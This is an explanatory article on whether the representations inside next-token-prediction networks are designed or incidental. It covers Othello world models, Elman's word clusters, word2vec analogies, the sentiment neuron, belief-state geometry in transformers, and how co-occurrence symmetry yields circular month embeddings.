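# Whether the Structure Inside Prediction-Trained Neural Networks Is Designed or Incidental

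## What "designed" and "incidental" mean for a trained network

Neural networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence often organise information internally in ways that nobody specified. In a much-studied case, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. They could then read the position of the discs from the numbers inside the network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the finding with seven language models.

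Researchers disagree about where such structure comes from, and this affects what they build. Much of the disagreement concerns world models, which are internal representations of the state and rules of whatever produced the data. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting in September 2025 that world models would form by themselves, given enough varied data. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought world models would need an entirely new architecture.

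### How prediction training works

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single symbols, all from a fixed vocabulary. The Othello network had a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut to four words, its illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

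Training needs a single number for how bad a prediction was. For language models this is the cross-entropy loss, which at each position comes down to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed:

loss = −log p(true next token)

If the training text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The loss would be zero if the network gave the right word a probability of 1. The average of this loss over all positions in the text is the prediction objective, the only score that training is set up to improve. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains each right answer.

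Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Just before the probabilities come out, the network holds a raw score for each token, and calculus gives the effect of each score on the loss: it equals the predicted probability, minus 1 for the token that was right. When "all" is right, the values are −0.56 for "all" and +0.33, +0.15 and +0.08 for the other three words. The loss therefore falls if the score of "all" goes up and the others go down. An algorithm called backpropagation carries these four numbers back through the network and computes a slope for every weight, the weights being the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. Each weight w then moves a little way downhill:

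w ← w − η · ∂loss/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over batch after batch of text.

Those four numbers don't specify what the network should represent on the way to its answer, but the network can still learn a great deal from them. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model will predict what follows "The square root of 4 is" more reliably if it has learned some arithmetic, and what follows "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" if it has learned some literary history. A model trained on text that often includes "The professor said that he" may likewise learn to associate professors with men. Learning any regularity that improves prediction lowers the loss, whether or not we want the model to learn it.

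### Inside a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a set of layers that communicate through a shared channel. The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers it has learned for that token. The list has 512 numbers in the Othello network and tens of thousands in large models. This vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each position in the text. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. A last matrix turns the final sum into a score for each possible next token.

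Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. A head compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from that position and each earlier one, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average the "value" vectors from the same positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. A transformer with no layers can use only the current token, and Elhage and colleagues show that it predicts best by approximating how often each token follows each other token, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

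Engineers choose the data, how to split it into tokens, the architecture, the loss, and settings such as the learning rate. These choices can have effects that nobody intended. For example, developers often filter toxic language out of web text. Jurafsky and Martin report that models trained on the filtered text are somewhat less toxic but also worse at detecting toxicity.

The engineers do not write the weights. These start out as random numbers, and everything specific that the network later does comes from the millions of small corrections made during training. Li and colleagues did not even tell their network that square C4 lies next to B4. If that fact helped with prediction, the network had to learn it from the moves. Elhage and colleagues remark that the creators of large models routinely discover capabilities they did not know about, even years after training.

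### Representations and how to examine them

A representation is a pattern of numbers inside a network that carries information about its input. These numbers, called activations, change with every input. A feature is one piece of information that the network represents, such as "this square holds a black disc" or "this review is favourable". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations, and measure its strength by how far the current activations lie along that direction.

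A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. For Othello, Li and colleagues ran games through the network, recorded its activations together with the true state of each square, fitted the probe to 80% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. Their linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, did little better on the trained network than on an untrained one, whereas probes with one hidden layer recovered the board from the trained network with few errors. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported a linear representation of the board in the same network.

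A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the representation while the network runs and check whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board.

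### Four possible origins

"Engineered or incidental?" allows for two answers, and at least four are possible.

A feature is *designed* if somebody put it there on purpose. For example, in *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) gave a network a memory by adding units that copied its previous internal state through connections whose strength was fixed at 1.0 during training.

A feature may be *required*, meaning that good prediction is impossible without it. One of Elman's tasks was a stream of bits in which every third bit was 1 if the two before it differed and 0 if they matched. A network that has not retained the first bit of a pair can predict the third only at chance, with an average cross-entropy of ln 2 (about 0.69), while a network that has retained it could reach zero. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*,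 found something similar on a larger scale. Their network learned to predict strings from a small artificial grammar, and its hidden layer came to encode whatever information about the path so far through the grammar mattered for prediction.

A feature is *favoured* if the learning process tends towards it even though other solutions would predict equally well. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a network with a single unit that tracked the tone of a review, though the network could have spread the same information over thousands of units. They suggested that the network's gates, which act on each unit separately, may encourage this. A transformer's residual stream has no comparable bias, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

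Finally, a feature may be *accidental*. Li and colleagues ran their probes on an untrained Othello network with random weights. The probes got about 26% of squares wrong, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty". Random weights transform the list of moves without erasing all the information in it, so the probes can still recover some of the board.

Telling these apart takes experiments, such as retraining the network from different random weights. Structure that the learning process favors should reappear, and a fluke of one starting point should not. The leak in the Othello network would also reappear, but only because any random network would share it, so the useful comparison there is with the network before training.

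A feature can have several origins. Prediction may require the network to represent a piece of information, but not in any particular form. The learning process may then determine the form, and the information may help with prediction only because of the training data an engineer chose.

### Intention and explanation

Whether people wanted or expected a feature is a separate question from whether the prediction objective explains it, which depends on the data and the loss. Discussions of surprising abilities often confuse the two. Nolfi's *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* reviews abilities that have no direct connection with predicting the next word, and asks whether one could predict the full set that such models might develop. An ability can completely surprise a model's makers even if analysis later shows that it follows from the objective.

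The mathematics shows that, in a transformer without layers, the weights that best meet the training objective approximate a table of word pairs, whether or not anyone intended one. Elman did intend the copying units in his network, but the objective doesn't explain them, because training never changed the connections that do the copying.

### Elman's word classes

Elman also reported one of the field's first surprises of this kind. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words, and Elman joined them into an unbroken stream of 27,354 words. The network had to predict the next word. Elman encoded each word as a string of 31 bits with a single bit switched on, so the code for "cat" was no more like the code for "mouse" than like the code for "smash". Any grouping of the words therefore had to come from word order.

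After six passes through the stream, the network's outputs came close to the true frequencies of the possible next words (the average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions). Elman then averaged the activations of the 150 hidden units for each word over all its occurrences and grouped the 29 averages by similarity, which produced a tree. Its main branches separated verbs from nouns. The verbs were divided by whether they take an object, and the nouns were divided into animate and inanimate. Within those noun groups, humans were separated from animals, and food from breakable things.

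In a further test, Elman replaced "man" everywhere with a new word, "zog", whose code the network had never received. Without any further learning, "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Elman compared this to a person guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its surroundings. But training had never adjusted the connections from the new word's bit, so its position in the tree must have come largely from the words before it. Tony Plate had warned Elman of a related weakness in the method, that averaging could produce such clusters even without learning because words of one class tend to follow similar words. Elman then clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual patterns, and no occurrence of a word landed in another word's branch. This answers the concern about averaging but doesn't show how much of the tree an untrained network would have produced, which is the kind of question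 the random Othello network was used to answer.

Elman chose the word classes himself, and his sentence generator used them to decide which words could go together. But he didn't encode them in the word codes or the network. The prediction objective explains, at least in outline, why the network learned them anyway, because words of the same class are followed by similar words, and a network that treats them alike has less to learn.

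### Arithmetic with word vectors

By 2013 researchers were training networks on real text to obtain word vectors, the lists of numbers that a network learns for each word. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig took theirs from a recurrent network that predicted the next word. One could do arithmetic with such vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose nearest word vector is that of "queen". *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), the paper that introduced word2vec, called this kind of result somewhat surprising.

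The same paper then introduced new architectures designed to preserve these regularities and make the arithmetic as accurate as possible. They learned by predicting a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from a word. So within a year, much the same feature had gone from unintended to intended.

An explanation in terms of the training task took longer. *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives the arithmetic from word statistics. Suppose that "man" and "queen" taken together predict roughly the same surrounding words as "king" and "woman" taken together. Vectors trained on surrounding words will then satisfy

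man + queen ≈ king + woman

and moving "man" to the other side gives the famous result. The approximation is only as good as the match between the two pairs, and statistical dependence between the words within a pair adds further error. The parallel between royalty and gender was in the text all along, and the objective carried it into the geometry.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, of Amazon product reviews. Training took about a month and used 82 million reviews, totaling 38 billion bytes. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the network's activations to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier relied on very few of the units, and one unit tracked sentiment almost by itself. A threshold on that unit's value classified 92.30% of a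 standard set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

Radford and colleagues also held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated reviews. At +1 the reviews were positive, and at −1 they were negative, though the negative ones sometimes contained a cheerful sentence. The researchers thought this might be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

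In *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI said it was "very surprised" that predicting characters had led to the concept of sentiment. It also described the project as an attempt to get good representations as a "side effect" of language modelling on a carefully chosen dataset. Radford and colleagues had picked Amazon reviews because they wanted a good representation of sentiment, and they argued that a network trained on novels could not be expected to learn one. So they had at least hoped the network would learn sentiment, and were surprised that a single unit represented it. They had a likely explanation for why the network learned sentiment, since the tone of a review helps to predict its wording. They had only the suggestion about gates to explain why it used a single unit, and they called that question open.

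The sentiment neuron may also matter less than its fame suggests. A later paper, *Interpretability and feature representations*, found that removing the neuron barely affected a classifier's ability to detect sentiment, and sometimes improved it. It also found that 100 randomly chosen units from the same network did better than the sentiment neuron. One unit was enough to read sentiment fairly well, but the network held the same information in many other places, which makes it harder to say that training had gathered sentiment into a single neuron.

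## Theory: what an ideal predictor has to keep track of

Sequences often depend on things they don't state, such as the opinion behind a review or the position on an Othello board. A network that infers these can better predict what comes next. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI argued in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this kind of intuition natural but not formal. They make it precise with a theory of optimal prediction that physicists developed for chaotic systems.

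### Hidden Markov models and beliefs

A hidden Markov model generates sequences of tokens. At each step it is in one of several states. It emits a token and then moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. For each token x, the entry in row i and column j of a matrix Tₓ is the probability that a model in state i emits x and is in state j at the next step.

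The best an observer can do is to hold a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the belief, here written b. When token x arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

b′ = bTₓ / sum(bTₓ)

Each entry of the product bTₓ is the probability, summed over all starting states, that the machine emitted x and reached a particular state. The entries sum to the probability of x under the old belief, and dividing by that sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

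Suppose there are two hidden states, A and B, and the machine keeps its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits "1" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise emits "0". The matrix for "1" has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18), and its first entry is 0.8 × 0.9.

The predictor starts from even odds, (0.5, 0.5). A first "1" gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives the new belief, (0.74, 0.26). The chance that the next token is "1" is now 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. A second "1" gives (0.538, 0.106), or about (0.835, 0.165) after division, and the chance of another "1" rises to about 0.701.

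| Tokens so far | Belief in state A | Chance that the next token is "1" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.644 |
| 1, 1 | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.862 | 0.717 |
| 0, 1 | 0.567 | 0.540 |
| 1, 0 | 0.433 | 0.460 |

In every row the chance of a "1" is 0.2 + 0.6a, where a is the belief in state A. The past affects the prediction only through a. Counting the ones is not enough, because "0, 1" and "1, 0" lead to different predictions. The belief never becomes certain because the machine may switch states at any step, and even an endless run of ones cannot raise a above about 0.872. Yet each further "1" produces a slightly different belief, so an exact predictor of this two-state machine has to distinguish infinitely many beliefs. As Shai and colleagues point out, predicting a sequence typically requires a more complex mechanism than generating it.

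A network could come close to the ideal loss with a small table of recent tokens, without ever computing the belief. Always answering 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.693 per token. The best prediction from the last token alone gives 0.651, from the last two tokens 0.638, and from the last three 0.633, so the gain from each additional token shrinks quickly. The argument for tracking the belief is therefore strict only for a predictor that is exactly optimal.

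### Predictive vectors

The theory doesn't require listing the hidden states behind real text, which nobody can do. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, group together pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future, and call each group a causal state. They prove that knowing the causal state allows predictions as good as knowing the entire past. No other summary that predicts equally well stores less information, and any that stores the same amount is the same grouping under different names, except possibly for pasts that have probability zero.

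The predictive vector expresses this summary in numbers. It fixes the probabilities of all futures, and for a hidden Markov model it is the belief. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, extend the update formula to a generalised kind of hidden Markov model that can represent any distribution over sequences. (They also study how networks split such vectors into parts.)

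*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes one exception to the match between the belief and the minimal summary, which occurs when hidden states are redundant. Suppose we split state A into two copies that emit the same tokens with the same probabilities and are equally likely to switch to B. No sequence, however long, could reveal which copy the machine was in. An optimal predictor needs the total belief in A and can ignore how it divides between the copies. So prediction forces a network to infer hidden causes only as far as they affect later tokens. For example, the network need not distinguish two authors who write exactly alike.

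Real training meets some of the conditions of these theorems, since text consists of discrete tokens and a language model predicts from the past alone. But the theorems assume that the exact probabilities of all sequences are known and that the process is stationary, meaning its statistics stay the same over time. Training supplies only a finite sample, and the opening of a novel differs statistically from its middle. Shalizi and Crutchfield write that most of their results extend formally to non-stationary processes, though they are unsure how much the extensions mean. The theorems also don't show that gradient descent will find the ideal summary they describe.

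### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai and colleagues therefore looked for the belief in trained networks. They started with Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Repeated updating scatters these points in a fractal pattern. After training a transformer on sequences from Mess3, they used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in its final residual stream onto the triangle, and the mapped points formed the fractal.

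The pattern sharpened gradually during training. When the researchers fitted the regression to only 20% of the data, the pattern still appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so regression alone could not have produced the pattern from arbitrary activations.

In Mess3, as in the two-state example, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so a network that represented only its next prediction would pass the test. Elman's stream of bits, in which every third bit depends on whether the two before it differ, avoids this problem because many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next bit. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states followed the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much more closely than the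 distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The researchers could not read the beliefs properly from any single layer, but they could from all the layers together.

These processes were tiny, and the networks were trained on nothing else. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. But the models typically predicted only about as well as a predictor that uses the last three to five tokens, so accuracy alone could not show that they tracked the belief. The better evidence comes from processes whose next-token probabilities do not determine the belief. In most of these, the activations held more information about the belief than the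 next-token probabilities could supply. Changing the represented belief also moved the models' predictions towards those implied by the new belief. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the additional information affects predictions beyond the current position.

### What a network can leave out

A small example from Shai and colleagues helps explain why training on the next token should preserve information about later ones. A machine endlessly emits "0", "1" and then a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" can tell that a random bit comes next. One who sees "10" can't tell whether the machine is about to emit its fixed "0" or its fixed "1", which are equally likely. Both observers should therefore give "1" a probability of 0.5. But if the next token is "0", the first observer has seen "010" and can be sure that another "0" follows, while the second has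 seen "100" and can be sure that a "1" follows. A predictor that treated "01" and "10" as the same would predict the next token equally well but the one after it less accurately.

A recurrent network has to preserve this difference. It reads one token at a time and passes on only its internal state, so information missing from that state is lost. Shai and colleagues use the earlier theory to show that a recurrent network can predict every next token as well as possible only if its state holds all the information from the past that is relevant to the future.

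A transformer can retrieve information from earlier in its context. Suppose each sequence begins with one of 1,000 equally likely code words, continues with ten random tokens, and then repeats the code word. At the first nine random tokens, the next token is also random, so knowing the code word doesn't lower the loss. A recurrent network must still carry the code word through all ten. A transformer can leave it out of the residual stream at those nine positions, then use an attention head at the tenth to fetch it from the start. Its loss on the repeated word can still be zero, while a network that has lost the word can do no better than ln 1000, or about 6.9. A probe on the first nine random tokens might therefore find no trace of the code word in a perfect predictor.

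Yet the code word belongs to the predictive vector at all those positions, because it affects the future. So even optimal next-token prediction does not force a transformer to hold the whole predictive vector at every position. Shai and colleagues say the implication is "much less obvious" for transformers than for recurrent networks, and they hypothesize that the information is present somewhere across the layers at each position. Their experiments support this for the processes they tried, but the code word example shows that it can't hold for every optimal transformer. The loss at a position doesn't explain why a transformer represents information there that is useless for predicting the next token.

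*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) formally separates the two requirements. A summary of the past is sufficient for the next token if it determines the next-token probabilities, which is a weaker condition than determining the probabilities of every possible future sequence. A network can drop any information that doesn't affect the next-token probabilities, or carry it without using it in the output matrix. But if the network merges pasts that have different next-token probabilities, its loss must rise. In the two-state example, a network that treats "1, 1" and "0, 1" alike, and likewise "0, 0" and "1, 0", has an average loss of 0.651 instead of 0.638.

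Hong's results hold for any summary that satisfies the definition, but experiments have to determine whether a trained transformer has one. Hong treats successful probes of next-token predictions as evidence that one does, but not proof.

### Content and format

A network can usually store the information it needs in several forms. After one "1" in the two-state example, it could store the belief in A (0.74), the log-odds of A (ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05), or the chance of another "1" (0.644). Each of these numbers determines the other two, so all three support the same predictions. But if the network stored the log-odds, a linear probe could recover the belief only approximately, because the relation between the two is curved.

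The same freedom exists at a transformer's output. Hong shows that one can multiply the final vector by any invertible matrix, and the output matrix by its inverse, without changing any predicted probability. Such a matrix can stretch or skew the vector, as well as apply the rotations that leave a residual stream's behaviour unchanged.

Shai and colleagues report that Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves Elman's bit stream perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore requires the network to obtain the information but not to represent it linearly, though training seems to favour the linear form, which did appear in the trained transformers.

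The architecture also limits how a network can update its beliefs. The update formula computes each belief from the one before, token by token, whereas an attention layer processes all positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that attention heads perform a parallel but only partial version of Bayesian updating. Equations adapted to this constraint predicted the geometry of the representations in detail, along with the attention patterns that produce them.

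Longer training does not always close the gap between a transformer and the ideal predictor. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each. The prediction loss and the error in reading the beliefs with a probe fell together. In another network, trained for 100 million steps, the probe error eventually rose again and began to level off. A finite transformer cannot express the exact beliefs, so this one may have been settling on a nearby representation that it can express. A simple mathematical model of this idea predicted the levelling off but did not fit the curves closely.

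### Long-range structure

A document's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the next-token losses add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole document. A model with the lowest possible loss would therefore reproduce the distribution of whole documents, including all their long-range structure. Predicting that well could take an infeasible amount of computation. A writer can easily produce a sentence such as "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ..." by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that predicts from left to right has to factor the number, which computer scientists believe is intractable for large enough numbers.

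*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) takes computation into account. It considers a distinguisher, a small recurrent network that receives a prefix and the next k tokens and outputs 0 or 1. The distinguisher might, for instance, check whether a derivation contains an error. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations and for real ones.

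Their procedure trains a recurrent network to the lowest possible next-token loss, then does the same with a slightly larger one. If the larger network improves the loss by less than ε²/4k, the procedure keeps the smaller one. Otherwise, it tries larger sizes. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025. After this, no distinguisher within the chosen limits on size and running time has an advantage of more than ε over the resulting model. If the starting size is drawn at random from a large enough range, two sizes are enough with probability at least 0.9.

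The proof supposes that a distinguisher with advantage α exists. One could then improve the model by shifting probability away from the continuations that the distinguisher flags. This would lower the loss by at least α²/4k, and a slightly larger recurrent network could carry out the correction. So if slightly larger networks do not achieve a much lower loss, no such distinguisher exists, and nobody has to find or train one to establish this.

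The model's size grows polynomially with k, 1/ε and the size of the distinguisher, and does not depend on the document's length. Its running time can grow exponentially with k, and the factoring example suggests that this is sometimes unavoidable.

The theorem's main condition is that the network reaches the lowest loss possible for its size on the true distribution of text. Gradient descent on a finite sample isn't guaranteed to meet this condition, and Cao and Vempala leave open how much data would be enough. The theorem also covers recurrent networks, while most language models are transformers. It constrains a model's output more than its internal workings. The units that serve as a recurrent network's working memory must carry whatever information later outputs depend on, but the theorem doesn't specify in what form.

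### Identifying latent concepts

A hidden quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, apart from harmless changes such as swapping labels. Researchers have used this idea to study whether networks that make similar predictions must also have similar representations, and whether those representations must match the causes behind the text.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models that score each token by comparing a vector for the context with a vector for the token, as language models do at their last step. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every context and token, their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map. This holds under a diversity condition, which requires the vectors to span all available dimensions. Nielsen and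 colleagues consider the condition easy to satisfy because GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

However, separately trained networks do not make exactly the same predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that making nearly the same predictions does not guarantee similar representations. They construct pairs of models whose predictions are arbitrarily close but whose representations are far from any linear map of each other. Both models assign almost all the probability to the same token in each context, but they arrange their representations of the contexts differently. The arrangement affects only the tiny probabilities of the other tokens, which contribute little to the average difference between the models' predictions. Image classifiers trained on a standard dataset also had comparable accuracy but dissimilar representations. On synthetic data, wider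 networks learned representations that were more alike, which suggests that inductive bias may be part of the reason when networks do agree.

Two papers go further and assume that discrete hidden concepts generate the text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) examines when next-token prediction can recover these concepts. According to *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), a model's representation of its context is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts given that context, provided the context leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. That condition is reasonable for a concept such as which language a long document is in, but doubtful when the context is only a document's first few words. It fails in the two-state example, where the belief in A never exceeds 0.872. It is hard to check for real text because nobody has a list of the true concepts.

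*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) presents a theorem that does not assume hidden concepts. If a model predicts accurately, the distance between the vectors it uses to score two tokens at its output reflects how differently the contexts of those tokens are distributed. This gives a mathematical form to Elman's finding that a network trained on word order grouped words of the same class together. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, the rank correlation between the distance between vectors and the difference between context distributions was 0.79.

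Wang's guarantee contains an error term, the square root of the ratio of the prediction error to the rarer token's frequency. For a word that makes up one token in a million, keeping this term down to 0.1 would require an average prediction error of 0.00000001. The theorem can therefore be almost uninformative about rare words even when it is informative about common ones. The theorem also describes the best solution for the true distribution of text, which Wang presents as an idealisation.

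*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the steps of a solution, such as substituting an expression or reusing an earlier result, as the hidden causes. Kong and colleagues prove that the distribution of written solutions determines these steps up to relabelling, provided, among other things, that different steps have different visible effects. They also show that if the training data contain one standard solution per problem, the same steps nearly always occur together, and a model can fit the data perfectly without separating them. They study further training on worked solutions, but the same obstacle applies to the original prediction training, because representing two causes separately does not improve prediction if they always occur together in the text.

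## Theory: how regularities in the data shape representations

A network can predict optimally while storing information in many different forms, yet language models repeatedly develop the same ones. They represent the months as a circle and historical years as a curve, and linear probes can recover a map of cities from their activations. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive all three shapes from one property of text: how often two months, years or places occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are.

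### From word counts to word vectors

The derivation starts with word2vec and similar models, which learn only from which words occur near each other. Imagine a table with a row and a column for every word. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The entry for the pair is

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they occur together three times that often, and about −0.67 if half that often.

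Training adjusts the word vectors so that their dot products match the table as closely as possible. The vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so the match can't be exact, and the best approximation uses the table's leading eigenvectors, the ones with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that multiplication by the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each leading eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, which is the word's entry in the eigenvector (scaled to length 1) times the square root of the eigenvalue. Karkada and others had shown in 2025 that word2vec-style training comes close to this solution, so one can predict the vectors from the table without training a model.

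### Four seasons on a circle

Suppose the entry is 4 for a season with itself, 2 for neighbouring seasons and 1 for opposite ones. (Real entries never exceed 2, but rescaling the table changes only the size of the result.)

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Multiplying a list by it replaces each season's number with a weighted sum of all four, and the weights depend only on the distance between seasons. A wave that runs round the year comes out as the same wave, only taller or shorter. That is why sines and cosines are eigenvectors of this matrix:

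| Pattern | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Cosine, one cycle a year | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Sine, one cycle a year | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Two cycles a year | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

As a check, multiplying the spring row by the cosine gives 4×1 + 2×0 + 1×(−1) + 2×0 = 3, which is three times the cosine's value of 1 for spring.

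The constant pattern gives every season the same coordinate, but the repeated pair distinguishes them. After scaling, its two coordinates are (1.22, 0) for spring, (0, 1.22) for summer, (−1.22, 0) for autumn and (0, −1.22) for winter. The seasons lie in calendar order on a circle of radius 1.22. The shape is a circle because the pair's two eigenvalues are equal. If writers contrasted summer with winter often enough to raise the summer–winter entry from 1 to 2, the sine's eigenvalue would fall to 2, and the seasons would lie on an ellipse.

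The last pattern adds a third coordinate to the circle's two, +0.5 for spring and autumn and −0.5 for summer and winter, which bends the circle into a Pringle shape. With all four coordinates, the dot products reproduce the table exactly. For example, the dot product of spring and summer is 2.25 + 0 + 0 − 0.25 = 2.

### Months, years and maps

In English Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the months' part of the table was nearly circulant, and its entries fell roughly exponentially as the interval between months grew. This smooth decline gives the slowest waves the largest eigenvalues, so the two leading coordinates are the yearly sine and cosine, and the months form a circle. The symmetry is approximate, but when Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, replaced every entry from a smaller sample of Wikipedia with the average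 for its interval, the averages still accounted for 87% of the variation.

Years don't wrap around, so 1700 is not next to 2020. The matrix entries still depend on the interval between two years, but the pattern stops at the ends of the range, and the eigenvectors become waves with a fractional number of cycles. Plotting the two slowest waves against each other gives an open curve. In the Wikipedia embeddings, this curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years that they don't fit the pattern of the others.

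For the map, Karkada and colleagues built a table for 48 US states in which each entry depended only on the distance between two states, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the country, as did the leading patterns in the Wikipedia embeddings, in a text embedding model and in Gemma 2 2B, Google's small language model. Linear probes can recover coordinates from these slow waves because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. In the idealised case, halving the bound on a probe's squared error requires about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

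The months and years in Gemma also matched the predicted shapes, with some departures caused by how Google's engineers split text into tokens. Gemma reads years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar representations. Its strongest pattern for the states separates names with two tokens, such as New York, from the rest. Because "May" is also a verb, its vector sat off the circle of months in the Wikipedia embeddings. When Gemma read "The month of the year is May", this distortion faded from layer to layer. The theory covers fixed word vectors and doesn't explain how a model uses context to do this.

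### Deleting the months' own statistics

To test whether the circle comes only from how often months occur together, Karkada and colleagues set every entry between two months in the table to zero, the value for chance. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they edited the table rather than the text. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the full table of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May"), and the dot products between them were close to the original entries.

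Their explanation is that many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose the time of year t is a hidden variable that raises or lowers the probability of each word i:

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

Here tᵢ is the word's season and g is a bump that peaks there. How often two words occur together, relative to chance, then depends only on the gap between their seasons, so the co-occurrence table for the seasonal vocabulary is a large circulant. Its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The edit changes only 12 × 12 entries, so in a large vocabulary it barely changes the leading eigenvectors.

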